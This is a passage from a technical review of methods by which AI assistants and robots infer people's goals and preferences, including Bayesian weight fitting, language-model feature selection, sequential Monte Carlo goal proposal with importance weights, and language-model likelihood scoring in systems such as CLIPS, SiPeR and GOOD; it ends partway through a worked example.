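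The team tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. In each study, one group only made choices. A second group also saw three statements, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", after each choice and could confirm or remove each one. A third group could move each statement along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

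The system combined choices and edits by finding the weights w that minimise

−Σ ln P(choice | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − e‖²

The first term is small when the weights predict the person's choices well. The second pulls the weights towards zero, and the third pulls them towards e, the weights that the edits imply. Together, the last two terms act as a bell-shaped prior centred on μe/(λ + μ), so a larger μ gives the edits more influence.

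The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fitting. It also gives participants' preference between two written profiles of themselves, where a positive score favours the profile that used their edits.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: named directions against random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Accuracy: confirm or remove, against no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
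| Accuracy: five-step scale, against no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Profile preference: confirm or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Profile preference: five-step scale | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Ten random directions are a weak comparison, since most have little to do with anything people care about. The team also tried the ten directions along which the options differ most. In the moral dilemmas, the named directions predicted choices better than these ten did, and in the film study they did about as well, even though the named directions captured only about 15% of the variation between options. Restricting the model to ideas with names therefore did not reduce accuracy in these two studies.

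Editing improved accuracy in three of the four cases. It helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. In the fourth case, people confirmed or removed statements about films. Their edits didn't improve the predictions, but they still clearly preferred the edited profile and rated its predictions as more accurate.

One reason could be that participants had just approved the statements behind the profile, so it would look right to them whether or not it predicted their next choice. Another possible reason is that the accuracy figures use settings the team tuned afterwards, while participants rated profiles from the live version, which gave the edits too much influence for moral dilemmas. Either way, a person's approval is poor evidence that an assistant has inferred her preferences correctly. Participants in the OPEN study were similarly unreliable when they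 ranked their own interests.

### Choosing features for robots

Robots usually learn from demonstrations, which show how to do a task but not which parts of the task matter. If someone guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, they may be trying to protect the laptop, keep the arm close to themselves or avoid the table. Several recent projects from one MIT laboratory use a language model to narrow down the possible reasons.

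*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes each moment of a robot's coffee delivery with 19 numbers, such as the position of the robot's hand and the height of the table. Given an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks which numbers are relevant. When the instruction was clear, it marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague commands like "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of the numbers it marked were irrelevant.

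The team had GPT-5 clarify vague commands by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path to the same place. If the person had taken a wide path around the table, "Stay away" probably meant the table. GPT-5 found the right meaning 76% of the time. Clarifying the commands made GPT-4o's selection more precise, but it now missed 12% of the relevant numbers.

The obvious way to use such a selection is to delete everything the model calls irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues compared this with a gentler method. It adds random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalises the reward for changing in response:

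penalty = Σ |R(s with number j disturbed) − R(s)|, over every j marked irrelevant

The penalty discourages the robot from using those numbers but doesn't prevent it. If GPT-4o has wrongly dismissed the laptop's position, enough demonstrations can still show that it matters. When GPT-4o made the selection, deleting the numbers outright did poorly, especially with many demonstrations, because the extra evidence concerned numbers that the robot could no longer use. With the penalty, the robot kept learning. A similar method that used the instruction but no selection needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

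The same principle applies to OPEN's tenth topic. A language model's guess that something is irrelevant should lower its prior, not set it to zero. Merker and colleagues do this with their robot by having a language model estimate how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The more likely it is, the more tightly the prior on that feature's weight is concentrated around zero.

In all of these methods, the robot can only select from measurements it already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can create new ones when a person complains. If she says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o checks whether the robot's features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it. It then widens the feature to cover other electronics and removes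 features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. As in the earlier methods, the robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features dropped to 0.59 when it needed to widen an existing one. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole feature list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so dividing the job into small decisions made the language model more reliable.

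FLEX also did well with 12 participants who typed their own corrections. They rated it higher on task performance, on understanding what they meant and on avoiding unintended consequences than the system that could only add features. But the researchers had assigned the participants goals, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Almost anyone would share these goals, which favours a method that relies on a language model's common sense. For someone who worries about her laptop but doesn't care about her old phone, the robot would generalise too far. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

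### What a list of weights leaves out

A goal is still missing from the hypothesis space if the language model doesn't list the feature it depends on. OPEN prompts the language model for topics, so no weight represents a reader's desire to avoid distressing news, whatever its topic. In the film study, each film's description includes its director and leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions concerns either, so a viewer who will watch anything with her favourite actor appears to have an odd mixture of tastes. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas include efficiency, creativity and financial prudence, but none is explicitly about fairness or harm to others.

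The fitted weights may not show that a feature is missing. If the reader's choices have nothing to do with the listed topics, all ten weights will shrink towards zero, and she will look like someone who doesn't mind what she reads. These near-zero weights are the counterpart of the low β that Bobu and colleagues used to detect missing goals. If distressing articles are often about politics, OPEN will instead learn that she dislikes politics and may then recommend a distressing article about health. Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version could look for new features when its uncertainty grows, but in this case its uncertainty may well fall. FLEX can add the missing feature, provided that the person notices the mistake and complains.

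Even with the right features, a weighted sum has trouble representing an absolute rule such as "never buy dairy". Suppose a shopper always refuses dairy, and an assistant learns her dairy weight from choices between products that are otherwise identical. Its prior for the weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.2. After 20 refusals, the most probable weight is about −2.4. With that weight, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she would still take the dairy product about one time in twelve. If her favourite brand is worth 1.5 to her and a discount is worth 1, the assistant will recommend discounted butter from that brand, because their total of 2.5 exceeds the dairy penalty of 2.4. After 100 refusals, the weight has only reached about −3.7, because each new refusal is less surprising than the last and so changes the estimate less.

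A designer could give dairy a fixed penalty large enough to mean "never", provided the total from the other features is bounded. The designer would then have to know in advance which of this shopper's wishes are absolute. The shopper could explain that in one sentence, but neither OPEN's pairwise questions nor the five-step scale lets her write one. FLEX does accept sentences, but it uses them only to decide which features matter. If a user tells it to stay "even further away" from the laptop, it ignores the degree.

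An "only if" preference is harder still to capture. Suppose a shopper wants frosting on a vanilla cake but not on a chocolate one. With separate weights for flavour and frosting, her vanilla choices require a positive frosting weight and her chocolate choices require a negative one, so no single weight fits both. If the assistant sees equal numbers of each choice, it will set the weight near zero and infer that she doesn't care about frosting, even though she has a firm preference for each cake.

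Hwang and colleagues use a neural network for their reward, which can represent conditions like this but typically needs more data than fitting a handful of weights does. Alternatively, the assistant can keep the weighted sum and add a feature for the combination "frosted and vanilla". Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, far too many to fit from a few minutes of questions. A language model could pick the few combinations people are likely to care about, but this would only help if this shopper's combination were among them.

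## How candidate goals are generated

When a language model picks ten features, it fixes the assistant's hypothesis space before the person acts. An assistant that represents goals as sentences can generate candidates while it watches and replace those that stop making sense. It has to find good candidates among a practically unlimited number of sentences and weigh them without favouring the ones it finds easily.

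### Sampling instead of listing

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every goal in the hypothesis space. That sum has three terms when the possible goals are three trophies, but 10³⁰ terms when a goal can be any string of ten words from a vocabulary of only 1,000. Most of those strings are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones for a computer to score them all.

Each term can also require a lot of computation, because the assistant may have to work out how someone with that goal would act. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed for exact inference as G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the amount of planning per step and T the number of steps. An engineer can limit B, but G grows with the hypothesis space.

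A proposal distribution Q(g | a) generates candidate goals g given what the person has done so far, a, so the assistant does not need a full list of possible goals. The assistant samples a modest number of candidates and computes the prior and likelihood only for those. This approximates the posterior well if the sampled candidates include most of its probability.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, shows how much it helps to base proposed hypotheses on the evidence. People in the experiment saw a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set. Ellis gave the numbers to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and had it write possible descriptions, such as "powers of two". With 50 to 100 descriptions per problem and a prior fitted to human judgments, the model matched people's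 average ratings very closely, while an earlier model of the same task had considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. When Ellis generated descriptions without using the numbers, the match was poor because random guesses rarely included the right descriptions.

### Correcting for goals that come up easily

Suppose "fewest calories" has a prior of 80% and "no dairy" 20%, and the shopper's choices fit both equally well, so the posterior should also be 80% and 20%. If the proposer generates goals in proportion to their priors, 100 draws will contain about 80 copies of the calorie goal and 20 of the dairy goal. If the assistant then weights each copy by prior times likelihood, the calorie goal gets 80 × 0.8 = 64 and the dairy goal gets 20 × 0.2 = 4. The assistant ends up 94% sure of calories because it counted the prior twice, once in the number of copies and again in their weights.

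The remedy is to divide by the probability of proposing the goal:

w(g) = P(g) P(a | g) / Q(g | a)

This is the importance weight. In the example, all 100 copies now get the same weight and the posterior returns to 80% and 20%.

An assistant can count evidence twice in the same way. If the proposer's input includes oat milk in the basket, it will generate "no dairy" more often, and the same oat milk will then count in favour of "no dairy" again through the likelihood. The division corrects this too, but only if every goal with nonzero posterior probability can be proposed.

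If the proposer draws from the prior without using the evidence, Q(g) equals P(g), so the two cancel and the weight is just the likelihood. Domke uses this in *Large Language Bayes* (2025), where a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many possible statistical models for it. The distribution the language model samples from serves as the prior, so nobody has to calculate it. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, notes that the sampling remains correct even if the language model writes the same hypothesis in many forms. That hypothesis then has a high prior, and whether the high prior is justified is a separate question.

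The drawback, as Ellis found, is that few of the candidates drawn this way from a large space will fit the evidence. The approach can still work in a small setting. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model writes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences from a description of her workplace, before her actions are observed.

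### Open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues built an algorithm that proposes goals from the evidence and does divide by Q. They tested it on Block Words, a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess it. After each action, the algorithm, open-ended Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), goes through six steps:

1. It proposes N new goals, using cues from the latest action and the current arrangement of the blocks.
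2. For each new goal, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned at every step since the start.
3. It weights each new goal by the joint probability of the goal and everything observed so far, divided by the probability of proposing that goal.
4. It updates the plans for the goals it already held and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. It draws N candidates from the old and new goals together, choosing in proportion to their weights.
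6. It merges identical candidates and adds up their weights.

Algorithms of this kind are called particle filters, or sequential Monte Carlo methods. The third step lets the algorithm add a goal late and still account for earlier actions, so a goal first proposed after the tenth action must also explain the first nine. The fifth step keeps the workload constant by copying likely candidates and dropping unlikely ones.

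The proposer is an n-gram model, not a large language model. It predicts each letter of a word from the few letters before it, and it encodes only spelling patterns and word frequencies. It usually proposes words that would complete the tower that the last action built. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it proposes goals that would require moving the block to reach one underneath. Failing that, it proposes words that would complete another tower.

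The exact value of Q is hard to compute even with such a simple proposer, because several towers can lead to the same word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead divide by the probability of the word given the tower the proposer picked. This gives the right weight on average as long as every tower could have led to that word.

In the main example, a player first puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", and the proposer suggests "pink". The player then puts "t" on the "p" block. A proposer on its own would keep suggesting "pink", since it is still an obvious way to complete "ink". But someone who wanted to spell "pink" would have moved the "p" onto "ink" instead of covering it with the "t". The planner therefore gives the action a low probability under "pink", and the resampling step will probably drop "pink".

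### What people guessed

Each of the 100 participants in the experiment watched 8 of 16 scenarios. They could guess any English word of three to eight letters that could be spelled with the blocks, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. The video paused several times so they could add or remove guesses. The analysis excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed any.

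The scenarios came in four kinds. In the easiest, the player stacked the blocks more or less in order, so completing the latest tower was a good strategy. Others included an action that ruled out an obvious completion, as in the "pink" example. Garden-path scenarios began with moves that suggested one word but only helped the player prepare for another. The rest used long or uncommon words, such as "chump" and "banish".

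Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the distribution of people's guesses with each method's, using a score that is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no words. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of candidates. Exact inference over all the valid words scored 0.31, and the proposer alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, though less so relative to the 0.44 that two random halves of the participants scored against each other. The team had also chosen the models' settings to match these same participants.

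The clearest evidence for combining proposals with planning comes from the scenarios with misleading completions, where both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposer alone. In one of these scenarios, the player put "m" on top of "f". People and the two methods that model planning treated this as evidence for "take" over "make" and "fake", but the proposer alone did not.

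The algorithm was also much faster than exact inference. These figures come from a laptop, using the quicker of two planner settings:

| Method | Candidates | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 145–807 | 7.31 | 15.3% |
| Open-ended SIPS | 2 | 0.08 | 17.7% |
| Open-ended SIPS | 50 | 0.95 | 17.8% |
| Proposer alone | 50 | 0.003 | 14.6% |

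Open-ended SIPS can beat "exact" inference because exact inference is exact only for the assumed prior and model of the player. With few candidates, the algorithm favours words that complete a visible tower, which probably helped in scenarios where players mostly built words that way. Increasing the number of candidates from two to fifty hardly changed the average result but reduced the standard deviation between runs from about 22 percentage points to 5.

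In one garden-path scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom". People kept these guesses after exact inference no longer favored them, and so did open-ended SIPS with two candidates. With more candidates, the algorithm mostly avoided this error because it proposes new goals at every step. The proposer on its own switched to whatever the latest action suggested, because it doesn't store earlier guesses.

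The researchers designed the moves for "chump" to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people thought of "chump" only at the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two candidates also generated it only then. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two actions earlier, despite its low prior. Open-ended SIPS can't infer a goal until its proposer generates it, whatever the goal's prior.

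The importance weight compensates for this only on average. Suppose a proposer generates "no dairy" once in 1,000 draws, and the assistant draws ten candidates after each of ten choices. The chance that "no dairy" ever comes up is less than 10%. If it does, dividing by the proposal probability multiplies its weight by 1,000. That balances out the many runs in which it never appeared, but it doesn't help a shopper whose only run is one of those.

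### Language models as proposers

A large language model can generate goals such as "no dairy", which an n-gram model of letters can't, but the assistant then usually can't calculate Q, the probability of generating a given goal. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities of their outputs. Even if they did, the assistant would have to add up the probabilities of the many possible wordings of the same goal.

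Ellis faced this problem with GPT-4, whose probabilities weren't available. Ellis deleted duplicate hypotheses and weighted each remaining one by its prior times its likelihood. How often GPT-4 wrote a hypothesis then doesn't affect its weight, so neither the prior nor the evidence is counted twice. GPT-4 only determines which hypotheses are considered. This method needs a prior that a program can calculate. Ellis used either the probability that a small open language model gives to each hypothesis as a sentence, or a formula fitted to people's judgments. Deleting exact duplicates also doesn't remove paraphrases.

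*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) instead builds a proposer whose probabilities are easy to calculate. GPT-4 Turbo revises the hypotheses that explain the data worst. The program lists the revisions alongside the current hypotheses and draws from the list at random, with each entry equally likely. It can then calculate a weight for each draw by dividing by that probability, and the paper proves that these weights are correct. But the proof assumes that every possible hypothesis could be drawn, while the program draws only from the list.

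The paper tested this on a game in which players build scenes out of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. On average, the method correctly predicted 6.55 of 8 new scenes, compared with 5.26 for people and 6.18 for a method that generated and refined a new set of hypotheses each time. The two methods also differed in how they searched for hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

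### Dropping the terms that nobody can calculate

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) leaves out both the prior and the proposal probability. It builds on a method in which a language model makes predictions from a rule written in words, then rewrites the rule after seeing its errors. That method keeps one rule and accepts every rewrite, so a bad rewrite can replace a good rule. The new version keeps ten rules as particles and offers two ways to update them.

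One version uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from the 1950s. The algorithm considers a rewrite h′ of the current rule h and accepts it with probability

min(1, [P(D | h′) P(h′) / (P(D | h) P(h))] × [q(h | h′) / q(h′ | h)])

Here D is the data and q(h′ | h) is the probability that the language model rewrites h as h′. The last fraction serves the same purpose as the division in the importance weight. Zhang and colleagues keep only the ratio of likelihoods, P(D | h′)/P(D | h), calculated on the latest ten examples. They say that neither the prior nor q can be evaluated for a whole written hypothesis. A program could calculate the probability of one exact rewrite with an open model such as Llama 3, which they used, but they treat the model as a black box so that the method also works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

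The full formula guarantees detailed balance, but that guarantee no longer holds without the dropped terms. Detailed balance means that, in the long run, the algorithm moves from any rule A to any rule B as often as it moves back, so the share of time it spends on each rule equals that rule's posterior probability.

Suppose a language model rewrites "no dairy" as "vegan" half the time, but "vegan" as "no dairy" only 5% of the time. If both goals have the same prior and explain the shopper's choices equally well, the assistant should spend half its time on each. Under the full formula, it accepts only a tenth of the moves towards "vegan", which offsets how much more often they are proposed. Under the shortened formula, it accepts every move and so spends 91% of its time on "vegan". In a case like this, the target is not close to the true posterior, although Zhang and colleagues describe it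 as close.

The other version uses sequential Monte Carlo. It weights each rule by how well the rule predicts the latest 40 examples, and the weighting starts weak and increases to full strength. When a few rules have most of the weight, it resamples. The language model then rewrites all ten rules, making small changes to the better half and larger ones to the rest. Weighting by likelihood alone is correct when the rules are independent draws from the prior, as in *Large Language Bayes*. Here, the language model has already received some of the data when it writes and revises the rules, so the algorithm counts that evidence twice. In the published pseudocode, the last rewrite comes after the last weighting, so the final weights were computed for the previous versions of the rules.

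Despite these shortcuts, the second version did very well. In one task, the language model had to discover that a sequence of four numbers belongs to class 1 if its digit sum is even. These are average accuracies on new sequences over three repetitions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run of the original method | 87.2% |
| Five runs, majority vote | 67.2% |
| Five runs, best one picked using the test answers | 100% |
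| Ten particles, Metropolis–Hastings | 90.6% |
| Ten particles, sequential Monte Carlo | 100% |

The majority vote did badly because in two of the three repetitions only one of the five runs had found the rule, and the other four outvoted it. Weighting fixes this easily, because under the likelihood Zhang and colleagues use, a rule that gets all 40 recent examples right beats one that gets half of them wrong by a factor of more than 10²⁵. Even if the prior or the proposal probability were off by a factor of a thousand, the same rule would win. Testing the five rules on the training examples would probably have identified the right one too.

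Evidence about a person's goals is rarely so decisive. After eight choices, the assistant from the first section favoured calories over price by only 88 to 1, and a tenfold error would have changed those odds to 9 to 1 or 880 to 1. The results on digit sums therefore don't show that an assistant can safely leave out the correction.

The Metropolis–Hastings results also varied widely. Three sets of runs on digit sums, all with ten particles, had average accuracies of 90.6%, 97.2% and 75.6%. In a separate test, accepting every rewrite lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%, but that drop is about as large as the spread between the three averages. Both versions took roughly three times as long as five runs of the original method.

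Ten particles may also represent far fewer than ten distinct ideas. In one successful run, all ten expressed the digit-sum rule, in four wordings. That does no harm once the rule is right, but if an assistant's ten particles all meant "fewest calories", none would represent "no dairy". Open-ended SIPS merges repeated guesses easily because two copies of a word are spelled the same.

The other benchmarks were curve fitting, classification and another hidden-rule task. The sequential Monte Carlo version beat or matched a single run of the original method on all seven tasks. But none of the tasks required the language model to infer a person's goal from their actions. It had 100 labelled examples of each pattern.

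### Inferring intentions from demonstrations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closer to inferring human goals. A person demonstrates a task one to three times, and a model that reads images and text writes short programs that might describe what the person intended. One task was to put the largest triangle at the top right and all other triangles at the bottom left. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the person had intended it. The model then receives the scores, including which steps failed, and writes better programs, while the best earlier programs stay in the pool.

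The planner's scores improved the robot's success rate in a simulated world of movable shapes. On tasks that mainly involved where objects should go, the robot succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the model revised its programs without the planner. After one demonstration, the success rates were 30% and 19%. On tasks with conditions and counting, the rates were 24% and 14% after three demonstrations.

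Zandonati and colleagues say that their loop does not reweight programs in a principled way. The model writes the programs after seeing the demonstrations, and the loop does not divide each program's weight by the probability that the model would propose it. The weights therefore show how the programs in the pool compare, but they are not a reliable posterior. When the robot ranked a wrong program first, the pool often still contained the right one. The robot's top answer was right less often than people's answers were, but its top five included the right program about as often as people answered correctly.

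The cooking robot built by Ghose and colleagues is similarly better at proposing the right goal than at ranking it first. Its language model adds and removes candidate dishes as the person speaks and acts, and a score for how well each dish fits replaces importance weights. In 967 simulated sessions without clarifying questions, the robot ranked the right dish first 57.5% of the time and in its top three 98% of the time. The dishes were familiar ones such as pasta, salads and smoothies, which made them easy for the language model to propose.

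## How candidate goals are scored

An assistant comparing several candidate goals for a person must judge how well each one explains what the person has said and done. The noisily rational model gives a likelihood for actions, but there is no such formula for speech. If a shopper says "I'd like something sweet", the assistant needs another way to judge how much better "cocoa" explains the sentence than "noodles" does.

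Researchers have used language models to fill this gap in at least five ways:

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A goal and the person's exact words | The probability of those words | Typos and length change the score |
| Planner plus language model | A list of goals, a formal model of the task, actions and words | A posterior over the goals | Someone has to write the list and the formal model |
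| Verbal rating | A goal and the conversation | A number on a scale | The numbers have no fixed meaning |
| Pairwise judgment | Two goals and the conversation | Which goal is more likely | The answer doesn't show by how much |
| Likelihood ratio | One option and what the person said | The support for "likes it" over "dislikes it" | The ratio leaves out how common each case is |

### The probability of the person's words

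A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sentence gives the model's probability for the whole sentence. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) used this as the likelihood in the first version of GOOD, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They prompt a language model to play a person with a particular goal, then measure the probability it gives to what the shopper said. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable when the model plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles.

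If L(u, g) is the probability of the utterance u when the model plays someone with goal g, their formula is

P(u | g) = L(u, g) / Σ L(u, g′)

where the sum runs over the goals on the list. This isn't quite a likelihood. A likelihood adds up to one over everything the person might have said, while these numbers add up to one over the goals, which makes them a posterior with equal priors. The division does no harm, because it is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule. A more serious problem is that the published pseudocode passes no earlier belief into the update. If a shopper rules out dairy in her second message and asks for chocolate in her fourth, the ranking after the fourth depends only on how well each goal explains the request for chocolate.

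The list always includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If the shopper says "I'd like something refreshing", that sentence is more probable from such a person than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the assistant generates new candidates. This comparison gives the assistant a way to detect that every specific goal on the list fits poorly, which Bayes' rule alone does not provide. The assistant can still fail to notice that the right goal is missing. If a shopper who avoids dairy asks for oat milk, "fewest calories" may explain her request slightly better than no stated goal, and the assistant will then generate no new candidates.

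Token probabilities also depend on features of a sentence unrelated to its meaning. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives typos and text length as examples. Suppose each word is 10% more probable under one goal just because of how someone phrased that goal. Over five words this gives odds of 1.6 to 1, but over fifty words it gives 117 to 1, so the assistant can become very confident just because a shopper wrote more. A typo can have the opposite effect. A model playing someone who avoids dairy will give the word "dairy" a high probability, so if the shopper types "no diary please", the right goal loses much of its advantage.

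Ma and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters because many commercial models don't provide access to these probabilities. It did well at ranking goals on a multiple-choice test. In a test of the whole assistant with ten simulated shoppers, human raters scored its carts significantly higher than those of a version that just asked a language model for the most likely goal. But its carts didn't score significantly higher than those of a version that tracked no goals and acted on the conversation directly. A test with a simulated household robot showed the same pattern. With only 13 human evaluations for shopping and 19 for the robot, the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

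Putting the person's words inside a question can remove the effect of length. *AutoToM* (2025) asks a model whether an utterance is likely and allows only the answers A, "likely", and B, "unlikely". A program can then use the probability of the single token "A" as the score. The prompts also state that people who want to help say what they believe, while people who want to hinder say something else. The likelihood therefore depends on the designers' own theory of human behaviour, and errors in that theory will affect the scores.

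### Scoring actions with a planner

Someone who asks for "the red key" while walking towards a locked door has given two pieces of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine them in a system called Cooperative Language-guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS). It assumes that the person has a joint plan π for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes describes some of the next steps aloud. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the posterior is

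P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × Πₜ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, uₜ is what she says and sₜ is the situation. A planner supplies the last term through the noisily rational model. The middle term, which applies only when she speaks, needs a language model:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) P(c | s, π)

Here c is a formal command, such as "hand over key 1, which is blue". CLIPS simulates the plan a few steps ahead, picks out the important actions and forms commands from small subsets of them. The language model then gives the probability that someone would express each command in the words the person used. This is still a token probability, but the model only has to translate a command into English, not predict what a person with a certain goal would say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, without the extra training that makes a chatbot,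 because these models' probabilities were more spread out.

Multiplying the two terms can single out a goal when neither term does so alone. Suppose a person might want any one of four gems, with equal prior probability. Her words have a probability of 0.2 if she wants the yellow or the blue gem and 0.01 otherwise. Her movements have a probability of 0.6 if she wants the yellow or the green gem and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that she wants the yellow gem is 48% given her words alone, 43% given her movements alone, and 82% given both.

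CLIPS updates only on what the person does and says, not on the assistant's own actions. If the assistant treated its actions as part of the person's plan, the fact that it had stood still so far would count as evidence that she wants something that requires no help.

The team tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person and a robot collect keys and open doors to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household problems with between 6 and 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. This is the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

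| Method | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |
| GPT-4V, shown a picture of the puzzle | 29% | not tested |
| Human participants | 67% | not tested |

Some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal, so no method could have reached 100%. Guessing among four gems would give 25%, so actions alone were nearly useless and GPT-4V, a 2023 model, did little better than chance. CLIPS also closely matched people's average judgments (correlation 0.93). In the gem puzzles, an assistant that used only the person's words took 26% more steps to reach the goal than CLIPS did, and one that used only the person's actions took 68% more.

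A proper posterior also lets the assistant choose good actions while it is still unsure of the goal. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its probability. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, because that helps whichever of the two she wants.

These results depend on conditions that are rare outside a puzzle. The system's designers listed every goal in advance and described the environment in a formal planning language. The simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, so the tests give little evidence of how much CLIPS would help people who plan differently. CLIPS also evaluates every possible combination of goal, plan and command, which is impractical when there are many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sampling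 candidates instead, as open-ended SIPS does.

### Ratings and likelihood ratios

A language model can also judge a goal directly. Because of the problems with token probabilities, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model rate how consistent each candidate is with the conversation and treat the rating as a log-likelihood. Any chatbot can produce such a rating, and a typo is less likely to change it than to change a token probability.

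It is hard to decide what the ratings mean. If a rating is a log-likelihood, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a model rates "no dairy" 9 out of 10 and "fewest calories" 6, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of "no dairy". On a scale of 0 to 100, the same opinion might produce ratings of 90 and 60, and the odds would be about ten trillion to one. Someone has to calibrate the scale by checking how often goals that lead by a given number of points turn out to be right.

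Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What*, use a ratio of two probabilities instead. Their system, SiPeR, recommends products to customers in a virtual shop. For each item i in view, it calculates

rᵢ = P(what the customer said | she likes item i) / P(what the customer said | she dislikes item i)

and recommends the items with the highest ratios. In their example, a customer looks at blue jeans, agrees that the size is right, and still asks about other options. She eventually chooses grey trousers. A system that checks only her stated requirements would keep recommending the jeans, but her question is more probable from someone who doesn't like them.

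A long or oddly worded sentence is improbable under both hypotheses, so much of the distortion in token probabilities cancels in this ratio. SiPeR reduces this distortion further by converting each message into a short structured record, such as a request for alternatives, before scoring it. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of these records by hand and found that 98.8% were correct. They also trained the scoring model on shop dialogues, so its probabilities reflect what customers in those dialogues tended to say.

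Adding the likelihood ratio raised the share of cases in which the right item ranked first from 31.9% to 38.8% on one set of dialogues and from 34.0% to 39.4% on the other. The model has to score every item, so the time per turn grew from about 0.8 to 2.9 seconds as the shop displayed more items.

The customer can be unlikely to want an item even when its ratio is high. If she wants exactly one of 20 items, and each is equally likely beforehand, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 19. A ratio of 4 raises its probability only to about 17%. When all the items start out equally likely, ranking them by ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability, but an assistant that has to decide whether to buy something without asking needs the probability itself.

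### GOOD from proposal to action

The later version of GOOD uses pairwise judgments. Ma and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found that language models judge more reliably when they compare two options than when they score one. Each candidate is a short list of goals, and the algorithm repeats these steps for up to 30 rounds:

1. A language model reads the latest conversation and proposes new lists.
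2. The algorithm prunes lists that have become irrelevant or unsafe, along with those that have lost too many comparisons.
3. It draws 30% of all possible pairs of lists. For each pair, a language model reads the conversation and answers that the first list is more likely, that the second is, that both are equally likely, or that both are equally unlikely.
4. A win earns two win points, and a loss earns two loss points. Lists that tie as equally likely get one win point each, and lists that tie as equally unlikely get one loss point each.
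5. The algorithm uses these points to estimate how often each list would win, and how uncertain that estimate is. A list counts as certain if the estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02.
6. A planner receives the certain and uncertain lists together with the conversation, then chooses what to do. It might add flour to the cart, or ask about a list that is still uncertain.

The estimate in the fifth step comes from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With W win points and L loss points, its mean and variance are

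mean = (W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

variance = (W + 1)(L + 1) / [(W + L + 2)² (W + L + 3)]

Suppose list A beats B and C, while B and C tie as equally likely:

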